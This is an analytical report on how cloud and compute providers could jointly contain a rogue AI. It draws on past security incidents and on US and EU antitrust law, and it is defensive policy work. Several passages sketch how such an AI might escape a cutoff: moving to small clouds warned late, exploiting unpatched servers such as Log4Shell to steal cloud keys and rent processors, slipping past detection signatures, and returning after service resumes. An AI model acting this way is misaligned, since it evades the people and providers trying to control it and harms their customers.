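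The Federal Trade Commission also threatened legal action against companies that failed to protect consumers' data from the flaw. The Board heard anecdotally that the threat prompted many of them to act. If so, it was a selective incentive in Olson's sense.

Installing the patch took far longer than writing it. Researchers kept finding new flaws in Log4j, and Apache released three more updates by 28 December, so organisations that had patched promptly had to patch again. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on the problem, about 16 years of full-time work for one person. Many organisations didn't know which of their programs contained Log4j. Some software comes with a list of its components, but none of the groups that the Board asked about these lists reported using them to find Log4j.

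In July 2022, the Board concluded that many organisations had still not fully patched their systems and that vulnerable copies would remain for perhaps a decade or longer. It knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure, and attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted. But it warned that nobody collects reliable figures, since most victims don't have to report attacks.

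### Alibaba's duties to Apache and to China

Chinese rules require companies to report flaws in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Log4j wasn't Alibaba's product, but the rule would have covered any Alibaba product that contained it. According to the Chinese government, Alibaba told the ministry about the flaw on 13 December, 19 days after its engineer told Apache. In late December, Chinese and Western media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for reporting it too late.

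The Board asked the Chinese government about this but couldn't confirm the reason for any sanction. In its reply, the ministry called Alibaba's discovery of the flaw "worthy of recognition" and didn't mention a punishment.

Alibaba's engineer followed normal practice by telling the developers privately. If the ministry had been told within two days, a government would have known about the flaw well before a patch existed. The Board feared that Chinese officials could use such knowledge for spying, and that the reported sanction would discourage other researchers from warning foreign developers. The Board is an American body and takes a hostile view of the Chinese government, but the conflict would exist whatever the ministry's intentions, because if one member of an embargo has to tell its government about a flaw, the other members are in effect sharing it with that government too.

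A rogue AI could put a provider in the same position. If Alibaba found one on its machines, it might have to choose between warning Amazon at once and reporting to Beijing first. An American provider would have a similar problem if the FBI asked it to keep an investigation secret.

### Seven months of secrecy

Unlike Log4Shell, Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors, were under a long embargo. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and carries them out early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the result, but traces remain that a malicious program can use to read other programs' data. Cloud providers had particular reason to worry because customers sharing a machine might be able to read each other's data.

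Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, told the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws in their processors on 1 June 2017. Over the following months, the chip makers worked on fixes with Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Apple and developers of the Linux operating system, and they planned to publish the details together on 9 January 2018. But the Linux developers had to make some of their changes in public, and outsiders noticed how urgently they were working. The Register reported a serious processor flaw on 2 January, and the companies published the details the next day.

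The largest clouds had already done much of their work by then. Many smaller providers had received no warning and had to start from nothing. Several set up a chat channel to exchange what they knew. Intel hadn't told the US government's computer emergency team either.

Even seven months weren't enough to get the fixes right. On 22 January, Intel advised customers to stop installing one of its updates because it made some computers restart unexpectedly. An embargo makes such mistakes more likely, since only its members can test the fixes before release.

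The chip makers could take seven months because nobody was known to be exploiting the flaws. Providers that had found a rogue AI would have to act much faster. Leaving small clouds out would also do more damage than it did with Meltdown, when a small cloud that learned late put its own customers at risk. A rogue AI could move to a small cloud that learned about it late, which would undo the other providers' work.

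### Three companies under the same attack

In 2023, Google, Cloudflare and Amazon all had to defend against Rapid Reset, a new denial-of-service technique, while attackers were using it. A denial-of-service attack floods a website with requests until the site fails. Web browsers and servers communicate using a set of rules called HTTP/2, which lets a browser cancel a request it no longer needs. The attackers sent requests and cancelled each one immediately. The server still had to do some work on every request, but cancelled requests didn't count towards the limit on how many could be open at once, so the attackers could keep sending more.

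The attacks on Google peaked in August at 398 million requests per second. Kiner and April (2023), who work at Google, put this at 7½ times the largest attack the company had stopped the year before. SC Media's *Record-breaking DDoS attacks facilitated by novel technique thwarted* gives peaks of 201 million for Cloudflare and 155 million for Amazon. Cloudflare's *HTTP/2 Zero-Day vulnerability results in record-breaking DDoS attacks* (2023) reports that the company had been fending off these attacks since the end of August.

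The three companies disclosed the technique together on 10 October, about six weeks later. TechTarget's *'Rapid Reset' DDoS attacks exploiting HTTP/2 vulnerability* describes a coordinated disclosure in which each company published technical details.

This is the closest case to a handful of compute providers defending against a live threat, and the three companies handled it well. They clearly published together, but their announcements give little idea of how much they helped one another before that. Each company would have had to protect its own network even if the other two hadn't existed, and none depended on the others to make its defence work, whereas providers in a simultaneous cutoff would.

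Their silence also differed from the silence over Meltdown because the attackers already knew about Rapid Reset, so secrecy only stopped other criminals from copying it. Meanwhile, people who ran their own web servers didn't know they needed protection. *‘Rapid Reset’ DDoS Attack Hits HTTP/2 Web Servers* (Shread, 2023) reported on the day of the announcement that every modern web server was still vulnerable. Several makers of server software announced patches or plans for them that day, so they had probably received some warning, but their users still had to install the patches.

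### Protecting customers who have not updated

React2Shell was a flaw in React, free software that many websites use. On 29 November 2025, Lachlan Davidson reported to Meta, which created React, that an attacker could take over some servers by sending them a specially written web request. Meta confirmed the flaw the next day. By 1 December, React's developers had a fix and were working with hosting providers on temporary protection. They published the fix on 3 December, four days after Davidson's report (React, 2025).

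Vercel, which hosts websites and maintains Next.js, a popular program built on React, coordinated much of this. *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell*, published by Vercel, lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare, Netlify, Fastly and Deno among the companies it contacted before the announcement. The hosts set up filters to block incoming requests that look like the attack. These filters gave the websites behind them some protection without customers having to do anything.

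Vercel claims that every major hosting platform had protection ready by the time of the announcement. Davidson's website, *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, also credits the coordination with helping vulnerable users from the moment of publication. Neither source is neutral, since Vercel was describing its own work and Davidson later took part in Vercel's bounty programme.

Vercel set up that programme because attackers can disguise a request to get it past a filter. It offered $50,000 for each new way of doing so. It received 156 reports from 116 researchers, learned of 20 distinct techniques and paid $1 million for them. It updated its filter 20 times in the first 48 hours and shared the techniques with other hosts. Deno was the first to build a second kind of defence, which blocks the dangerous operation inside the running program. It shared the details with Vercel, which adapted the method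 and passed on its own version.

This resembles provider A paying for a detection tool that its competitors could use. Vercel had an unusually large stake because attackers were targeting its own software, and the others could easily copy the results.

The group came together through personal contacts. In CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel’s sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell*, Talha Tariq, who led Vercel's response, said he had contacted security leaders at Google, Microsoft and Amazon directly. He thought the industry needed a more lasting arrangement. As with the Conficker group, a response that relies on personal contacts can start quickly but may leave out companies that nobody in the group knows.

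Attackers were quick too. Security Affairs' *AWS* reports that groups linked to China began using the flaw within hours of the announcement. By mid-December, the security company Palo Alto Networks had confirmed more than 60 affected organisations, according to CyberScoop. On 11 December, React announced two further flaws and told everyone who had installed the first patches to update again.

Installing a patch doesn't remove an attacker who has already broken in. Kino and Yano (2026), in *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell*, studied a case of several attackers exploiting the flaw. They advise owners to install the patch and check for earlier break-ins, looking beyond obvious damage such as a defaced website.

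The rush to protect customers also caused an outage. On 5 December, Cloudflare was gradually rolling out a change that let its filter inspect larger requests. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so engineers switched the tool off, using a system that sends changes to every server within seconds. Switching it off triggered an old bug, and for about 25 minutes, websites that account for 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves returned only errors (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare had suffered a similar outage less than three weeks earlier and hadn't finished building the safeguards it planned afterwards.

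To counter a rogue AI, compute providers would want the same ability to act on every machine within seconds. Cloudflare could undo its mistake in minutes because it controlled the servers. If several providers sent out the same faulty instruction, some customers would lose their backups too.

### More flaws than people can fix

Project Glasswing is an attempt to find many software flaws before attackers do. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026 with eleven other organisations, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic gave them and more than 40 others access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model it considered too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release to the public. It also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model. Unlike a normal embargo, which limits who knows about a flaw, this arrangement limited who could use the tool for finding flaws.

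By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. They do much of this work separately, with each partner using the model mainly to search its own systems. They have promised to share information with each other, but only as far as they are able.

Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of them maintained by volunteers. The table covers flaws of all severities and combines figures from Anthropic's May update and its public dashboard, which Openwall (2026) quoted.

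| Stage, 22 May 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 23,019 |
| Reported to the developers | 1,596 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 |

Developers had thus patched about 6% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. They had patched 75 of the 530 rated high or critical, or 14%. Anthropic pointed out that most of the reports were recent and that its count probably missed some patches. But it admitted that the reports were adding to the load on already overworked developers, some of whom had asked it to slow down.

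Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) criticised Anthropic for withholding details that outsiders would need to check its claims. The security company VulnCheck calculated that at the pace of the first 60 days, just reporting all the suspected flaws would take about 2.4 years. That estimate assumes every suspected flaw is worth reporting, but about 9% of the serious ones that reviewers had checked were false alarms.

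Later progress is harder to judge. When the project was almost five months old, Garrity (2026) noted that Anthropic had just updated its public list for the first time since May. On 6 October, Anthropic announced that the project's members would move into a larger programme for vetted security professionals.

Better detection could overwhelm compute providers in the same way. If the hyperscalers built a system that flagged thousands of suspicious accounts a day across the industry, a neocloud with two security staff could investigate only a few of them, and a rogue AI could keep its processors even after its account was flagged.

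### What the small groups could control

The table compares the five cases. For Rapid Reset, the preparation time runs from the start of the attacks that Cloudflare reported.

| Case | Who prepared | Time before publication | What others still had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown and Spectre | Chip makers, large clouds, system developers | 7 months | Install updates; small clouds started late |
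| Log4Shell | Apache volunteers, after Alibaba's report | 15 days, no embargo | Find Log4j in thousands of programs and update it |
| Rapid Reset | Google, Cloudflare, Amazon | About 6 weeks | Patch other web servers |
| React2Shell | Meta, React developers, Vercel and other hosts | 4 days | Update websites, then update again |
| Glasswing | Anthropic and about 50 partners | Usually up to 90 days per flaw | Write patches and install them |

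In most of these cases, small groups quickly prepared fixes or temporary protection. Their success then depended on whether they controlled the vulnerable machines. Apache's volunteers controlled none, so their patch helped only people who learned about it, found Log4j in their systems and installed the update. The hosts that prepared for React2Shell could protect every website behind their filters within days, but websites elsewhere had to wait for their owners to patch them.

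These cases may give a distorted picture of how well embargoes work. An embargo that ends with no leak and no attack attracts little attention, so the famous cases are probably worse than average. But most of the information about Rapid Reset and React2Shell comes from companies with a reason to describe their own work favourably.

### Does cutting off computing power avoid the long tail?

A patch has to reach every computer that runs the flawed program. If a flaw affects 100 million computers and 99% of their owners install the patch, a million computers are still vulnerable. A provider that switches off a rogue AI on its own machines doesn't need its customers to install anything, so it avoids most of this problem.

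A cutoff is also harder to evade than the filters against React2Shell, because a machine without power can't run anything, while a filter has to recognise the attack however the attacker disguises it. Finding the right machines is still the weak point, since the AI may get past a signature just as researchers found 20 ways past Vercel's filter.

That leaves a smaller group of companies that didn't take part. Netlify's *Ongoing response to React2Shell* found that many attackers worked from machines at legitimate cloud hosts. The ten busiest blocks of internet addresses sent only 23.8% of the attack traffic that Netlify saw, so closing them would have left most of it untouched. If a rogue AI had spread as widely, a cutoff would have to reach far beyond the best-known providers. Still, even several hundred hosting companies are far easier to contact than the owners of a million computers.

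Unpatched computers could also help a rogue AI recover after losing its rented processors. The AI could use an old flaw such as Log4Shell to break into a neglected company server. The server might be too weak to run a large model, but it could contain passwords or keys for the company's cloud account, which the AI could use to rent more processors. Providers can close each account as they find it, but how many others the AI could take over depends on how many companies have left their systems unpatched.

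Unpatched programs also make it riskier to restore service after a shutdown, because an AI that used one to enter a company's cloud account could return the same way. The provider could first require the company to install the patch and check for hidden copies of the AI, but some organisations took months to deal with Log4j, and few businesses could survive being offline for that long.

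## Does antitrust law stop competitors from responding together?

The features that would help a few compute providers act against a rogue AI would also help them fix prices. They already know one another, they can reach agreement in one meeting, and each soon notices if another breaks the agreement. Antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree to do, exists partly because small groups are good at fixing prices.

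### Why authorities distrust small groups

Economists have a standard model of when a price-fixing agreement, or cartel, holds together. Suppose n equal firms sell the same service and jointly earn a profit of π each month by keeping the price high, so each gets π/n. A firm that secretly undercuts the others takes nearly the whole market for one month and earns almost π. The others then cut their prices, and no firm earns a profit after that.

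Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a dollar that arrives next month. For each firm, keeping the agreement forever is worth

π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (n(1 − δ)).

Cheating is worth π. The cartel is stable if keeping the agreement is worth at least as much, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

To sustain a cartel, two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5, three need 0.67, five need 0.8 and twenty need 0.95. Members of a larger cartel must be more patient because each earns less by staying loyal, while the reward for cheating is the same.

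δ also depends on how long the other members take to discover the cheating. At an interest rate of 10% a year, δ is 0.91 if they take a year, and the cartel can have at most 11 members. If they take a month, δ is 0.992 and the limit rises to 126. Real cartels are much more fragile than this, since the model leaves out new rivals and members who disagree about the price. But authorities still object when competitors exchange recent figures on prices, sales or customers, even if nobody has mentioned a cartel, because the figures let each firm catch a cheat sooner.

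*Two are few and four are many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) tested in the laboratory how the number of firms affects collusion. Participants played firms that repeatedly chose how much to produce, and the price rose as total output fell. Pairs sometimes colluded by holding back output. Groups of three produced about as much as theory predicts for firms that don't cooperate, and groups of four or five never colluded. Some of these larger groups competed so hard that they made almost no profit.

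Communication can make collusion easier. *Explicit vs. tacit collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) found that experimental groups of every size earned more when participants could communicate, and that medium-sized groups gained the most. The groups also kept colluding after the experimenters stopped them from communicating. An antitrust authority could reasonably fear that providers whose staff spend a month on daily calls about a rogue AI would also collude, and continue after the calls end.

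A provider that cheats on a price agreement wins customers from its rivals, while one that breaks a defence agreement by leaving a rogue AI running gains only some rent. A group of twenty providers might therefore manage a defence even if it couldn't keep prices up for long, and it would be less of a threat to customers than a group of three.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". The law firm Holland & Knight explains that the Supreme Court has long read this as covering only unreasonable restraints, and that courts use two methods to identify them. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up markets, rig bids or restrict output, are illegal per se, meaning courts don't examine their effects. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits for competition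 against the harm.

Companies are careful partly because of the penalties. The government can prosecute the worst violations as crimes, with prison sentences of up to ten years. Customers and competitors can also sue, and if they win they receive three times their losses.

A safety argument may carry little weight under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price for projects. It argued that low bids would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument because courts applying the rule of reason judge whether an agreement helps or harms competition, and the engineers were arguing that competition was harmful. The Court left that judgement to Congress.

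A group boycott is a joint refusal to deal with somebody. The Supreme Court once treated many boycotts as automatically illegal, even when the targets had done something wrong. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), clothing makers had agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The Court held that they could not police the trade this way even if the copying was unlawful.

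*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) narrowed the rule. A buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers had expelled a member without a hearing or an explanation, and the Court declined to condemn this automatically. In the boycotts it had condemned before, the companies had usually tried to harm a competitor by cutting it off from something it needed, had often dominated their market, and had no plausible claim that they were making the market more efficient. An expelled retailer that could still buy supplies elsewhere had to prove actual harm to competition. A year later, in a case about dentists, the Court added that the automatic rule generally applies when powerful firms boycott suppliers or customers to stop them from dealing with a competitor.

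### Applying the rules to a rogue AI

Sharing a technical warning is the safest thing providers can do together. The Supreme Court approved something similar in *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), where cement makers had told one another about contractors who obtained cement by fraud. A rival can't learn anything about prices from a fingerprint of an AI's weights or a list of network addresses. The name on a suspect account is more sensitive, but it is hard to see how one name could support a cartel. Providers would run an antitrust risk if they attached a list of all their large customers or a report on each provider's spare capacity.

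Suspending an account after a warning is also lawful if the provider decides by itself. Section 1 applies only to agreements, and a company is normally free to choose its customers. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need more than similar behavior by competitors to support a claim that they had an agreement. Plaintiffs often point to conduct that would make no sense for a company acting alone, but a provider has good reasons of its own to suspend an account that pays with a stolen card.

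To limit antitrust risk, each provider would check the evidence itself and warn the others without asking them to promise to act. But without promises, the providers would lack the certainty that a simultaneous cutoff needs. If Amazon tells Google that it will act at 2 p.m. and Google replies that it will do the same, a plaintiff could call the exchange an agreement.

The law is least clear about agreements to refuse a customer. Suppose Amazon, Microsoft and Google agree to close every account that a particular rogue AI controls, at the same hour. Two of the warning signs from *Northwest Wholesale* are present, because the companies are powerful and their customers need computing capacity. But the AI isn't their competitor, and closing its accounts doesn't help them charge anyone else more. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the providers would have a good defense, since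 customers want a cloud that criminals can't use against them. They wouldn't have to argue, as the engineers did, that competition is dangerous.

They could also present the cutoff as part of a larger, lawful project, such as a shared system for detecting rogue AIs. Antitrust lawyers call such a restriction ancillary. Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations* reports that the attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia consider a restriction ancillary only if it is subordinate to the project and reasonably necessary for it. An agreed hour for the cutoff would probably qualify, because an AI could otherwise escape through the provider that acts last. A permanent blacklist would be much harder to justify.

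The legal risk grows if the companies jointly refuse to serve a competitor. Suppose a neocloud won't inspect its customers, and the three hyperscalers agree to stop renting processors to it until it does. This would put pressure on the provider with the weakest safeguards, but it would also look like the classic illegal boycott, in which dominant firms deny a smaller rival something it needs. The same problem would arise if Google and Microsoft, which develop AI models themselves, agreed to stop hosting all of another developer's models because one copy had gone rogue.

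An agreement to slow AI development carries the most legal risk. Holland & Knight note that a court could treat it as a restriction on output, and that a safety justification probably wouldn't save it if the court saw no purpose beyond that restriction. They add that a promise to fund safety research jointly, with each company still setting its own pace, would look very different from a promise to slow down together.

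Emergency containment has a specific target and ends when the threat does, while the providers keep competing for every other customer. A slowdown would affect everyone who buys AI services and could last for years. A court could consistently forbid the slowdown and allow the containment.

### What the available protections cover

In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share federal antitrust enforcement, issued a joint statement on sharing cybersecurity information. According to an analysis on Mondaq, the agencies considered properly designed sharing unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covers technical information, such as signs of an attack, threat signatures and defensive measures, but not prices, costs, output, customers or business plans. It barely addresses what companies may agree to do once they have the information.

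The agencies don't appear to have withdrawn the statement, and officials still referred to it in September 2026. But it only describes how the agencies intend to use their own powers, so state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue. According to Mondaq's analysis, though, courts may find such guidance persuasive.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further by changing the law itself. Under the Act, private companies do not violate antitrust law when, for a cybersecurity purpose, they exchange information about a cybersecurity threat or help one another prevent, investigate or mitigate it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* notes that the Act applies to sharing among companies as well as with the government. The Act also protects companies from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules, which include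 removing personal information unrelated to the threat.

However, the Act states that it does not permit boycotting, or exchanges of customer lists, prices or competitive plans. A provider could argue that agreeing on a cutoff time counts as helping with mitigation, but its opponent would reply that the cutoff is a boycott. The Act's definition of a threat may also exclude some rogue AIs. It covers actions that may harm the security of a computer system or its data, which clearly includes an AI breaking into a company's cloud account but may not include one that attacks nobody and rents processors with money it earned online.

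Congress wrote the Act to expire after ten years. It has since lapsed twice and is now on its third short extension.

| Period | Status of the 2015 Act |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a temporary extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force under a second extension |
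| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a third extension |

So the Act protects companies at the start of December 2026, but only until the 11th unless Congress extends it again. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the annual defence bill passed by the House would renew it through 2035. In early November the Senate had not begun debating its own version. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) names Senator Rand Paul, who wants changes on free-speech grounds, as the main obstacle to a long renewal.

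Companies can describe a proposed plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. *What To Know As DOJ Antitrust Biz Review Letters Return* (Phelan, Folio and Worth, 2026) reports that the department has resumed issuing these letters. A letter covers only the conduct the companies described, and it doesn't stop anyone else from suing.

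The government can issue these letters quickly in an emergency. In March 2020, the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer urgent requests about the Covid-19 pandemic within seven days. In early April, the department cleared a plan by five competing medical distributors to work with the government on supplies of protective equipment. Seven days would be too long once a rogue AI was spreading, but providers could request a letter about a cutoff plan in advance.

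The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives companies stronger protection. Section 708 lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors to meet a threat to national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. The Attorney General must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. A company that follows the agreement then has a defence against antitrust claims and, in an emergency, against claims for breach of contract. The contract defence would help a provider whose innocent customers lost service.

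Section 708 is in force in December 2026 and doesn't need renewing, because Congress exempted it from the periodic expiry that applies to most of the Act's other powers. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* lists defence production among the authorities that Congress extended in September. But agreements under section 708 can be slow to set up. In the pandemic, the federal emergency agency FEMA didn't put an agreement on medical supplies into effect until August 2020, about five months after the national emergency began.

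The table shows how far each protection would probably cover the kinds of agreement providers might want. It omits independent suspension because that needs no protection from Section 1.

| Protection | Sharing warnings | Agreed cutoff of a rogue AI | Agreed slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 statement | Yes | No | No |
| 2015 Act | Yes, for a cybersecurity threat | Doubtful | No |
| Business review letter | Yes | Possibly, for a plan described in advance | Unlikely |
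| Section 708 agreement | Yes | Yes, if the government sponsors it | Doubtful |

Companies also used to have general guidance on collaborating with competitors. The Justice Department and the FTC issued it in 2000 and withdrew it in December 2024, saying it was no longer reliable for modern markets, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. Berger's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input for Guidance on Business Collaborations* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, later complained that the withdrawal "left millions of businesses in the dark".

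Nothing appears to have replaced the guidelines by late November 2026. The agencies asked for public comments in February and accepted them until 24 April. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the update as still under way and quoted antitrust experts who wanted to restore the old "safety zones", the conditions under which the agencies would normally leave a collaboration alone. Losing these zones has affected hyperscalers less than smaller firms, because the main one covered groups with no more than 20% of a market, and Amazon alone exceeds that share of cloud revenue.

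### The dispute over an antitrust waiver

The question became a public controversy in September 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to slow the development of their most capable models until safety research could catch up. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside the companies, companies in democratic countries would coordinate, and governments would eventually reach a global arrangement. Only coordination between companies raises a serious antitrust problem. The law firm Holland & Knight gives the example of an agreed checkpoint, where a model that can exploit software flaws at a certain rate must pass safety tests before anyone develops it further.

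Amodei acknowledged the legal difficulty. He wanted the US government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later described AI companies as asking Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The two requests are easy to confuse, and some criticism of the narrow waiver seems to have been aimed at the broad exemption.

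Ferguson responded three days after the essay. The Indian Express reports that he said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. In his view, regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the existing ones cooperate. He called this "moat-digging". He said he was giving his personal opinion, and he didn't name Anthropic.

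Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, similarly objected that a few companies with shared commercial interests shouldn't write the rules for AI under an antitrust waiver. Cohere competes with those companies, so it has an interest in the outcome, but a small neocloud could raise the same objection to a containment agreement drawn up by three hyperscalers.

Other officials thought a waiver was unnecessary. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, replied that AI has no exemption from existing laws, which are enough to deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that genuine cooperation on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. He also denied that AI companies have to coordinate to make safe products. Stanley Woodward, who then ran the division, invited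 any leading AI developer with a specific concern to discuss it, and mentioned the 2014 statement as a model. According to Mondaq's analysis, the department was considering new guidance.

OpenAI agreed that existing law allows some talks. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver for those conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore read the same law differently, though Amodei may have had more ambitious talks in mind.

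On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they claim that the heads of the other companies accepted Amodei's proposal by publicly agreeing with it on the day he published it. They argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

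The plaintiffs face a difficulty because public statements of support for an idea are weak evidence of a binding agreement. Amodei had also asked for legal permission because he thought some of the coordination might be unlawful without it. The court does not appear to have ruled by late November. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) still describes the case only as a new challenge to alleged coordination.

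The suit offers little reason to think that emergency containment is illegal. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow its own progress for safety reasons (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). But in July 2026, senior employees of several AI companies publicly asked for government help with a slowdown, and the plaintiffs use that statement as evidence that coordination had begun. A provider's lawyer might conclude that even a public call for joint emergency planning could be cited in a complaint.

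By November, many antitrust specialists had settled on a middle position. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of them about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Most rejected a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would be useful. One warned that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety against lost competition. Another noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also takes a middle position, arguing that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

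### The position in Europe

A response by American hyperscalers would also affect their European data centres, and permission from US authorities wouldn't make it legal under EU law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, as well as looser coordination known as "concerted practices". Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes, in a discussion of pricing software, that EU authorities can bring a case over an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement. Providers that discussed their spare capacity on a call could therefore face a case even if they agreed on nothing.

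Article 101 also exempts agreements that bring benefits such as technical progress, provided that customers get a fair share of those benefits, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. A short cutoff aimed at one AI has a good chance of meeting these conditions. Companies normally have to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies, although the European Commission can offer informal guidance. In April 2020, it sent a "comfort letter" to makers of generic medicines who wanted to cooperate on supplies for Covid-19 patients.

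Europe has a steadier legal basis for sharing warnings than the United States. The EU's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law that covers cloud and data-centre companies, requires member states to ensure that companies can share threat information voluntarily. The directive doesn't expire, but it doesn't exempt companies from competition law. The EU's antitrust chief seems no keener on a slowdown than Ferguson. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports the chief's view that competition among AI companies makes them safer.

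### How much of the obstacle is the law itself?

The lapses of the 2015 Act show the effect of lawyers' caution. Companies shared warnings lawfully before Congress passed the Act, and they could still rely on the 2014 statement when the Act expired. Yet in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026), Denis Calderone, an executive at the security firm Suzu Labs, says that some organisations stopped sharing entirely during the 2025 lapse until the protections returned. He gave no figures, and his firm benefits from demand for security services. But the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* also says the lapse changed how organisations should approach sharing.

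Even if the law never lapses, repeated short extensions can have the same effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) points out that they make it hard for companies to plan. A provider might spend six months negotiating a sharing agreement with its rivals, and the legal protection behind it could expire before anyone signs.

This caution can be rational. Suppose a warning would save other providers $20 million, and the sender's lawyers see a 1% chance that it leads to a lawsuit costing $100 million. The expected legal cost is $1 million, so the warning is worth $19 million to the group. But the sender bears all the legal risk while its rivals get the benefit, so even a small risk is enough to keep it silent, as in Olson's problem. By removing most of that risk, the 2015 Act can change a company's decision even when the sharing would already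 have been lawful.

The law itself is a bigger obstacle to an agreed cutoff. Three hyperscalers that closed a rogue AI's accounts together would probably win in court, but they can't be sure, and no existing guidance clearly covers them. The providers could remove most of this uncertainty before an emergency. They could write down what evidence they need, which accounts they would close, how long the cutoff would last and how a wrongly suspended customer could appeal. They could open the plan to small clouds on equal terms, and then ask for a business review letter or, better, a section 708 agreement. Either might take months, so the providers would have to apply well before an attack.

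The law itself is clearly the main barrier only to an agreed slowdown. Companies that want one would need Congress to change the law or the government to impose the limits itself. Compute providers need neither of these to warn one another about a rogue AI or to suspend its accounts based on their own evidence. If they fail to do so within hours, Section 1 will be a weak justification, though their lawyers may still cite it.

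## Why might rival providers withhold information or wait for each other?

Antitrust law allows a provider to warn its rivals about a rogue AI but doesn't require it to, and sending a warning can harm the provider far more than the loss of staff time. The recipients then have to decide whether to believe the warning. If they plan a simultaneous cutoff, each also has to judge whether the others will go through with it.

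### What a warning can cost the sender

If a rogue AI has broken into a provider's systems, the provider may hesitate to warn its rivals, because it can hardly explain what to look for without revealing an embarrassing breach. The rivals' salespeople could tell customers about it, and a bank already considering another cloud might switch.

The warning can also become evidence in court. Because it is dated, a victim of the AI can use it to show when the provider knew about the problem and how long the machines kept running afterwards. If the warning names an innocent company, that company may sue too. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit through which six large AI companies cooperate on safety. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that companies will also share less if joining a sharing scheme exposes them to formal reporting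 duties.

A detailed warning also gives away trade secrets. A signature for recognizing the AI shows competitors how the provider detects suspicious accounts, and a full description of what the AI rented might reveal which chips the provider has available. If the AI's weights belong to a customer, the provider may also have promised to keep them confidential.

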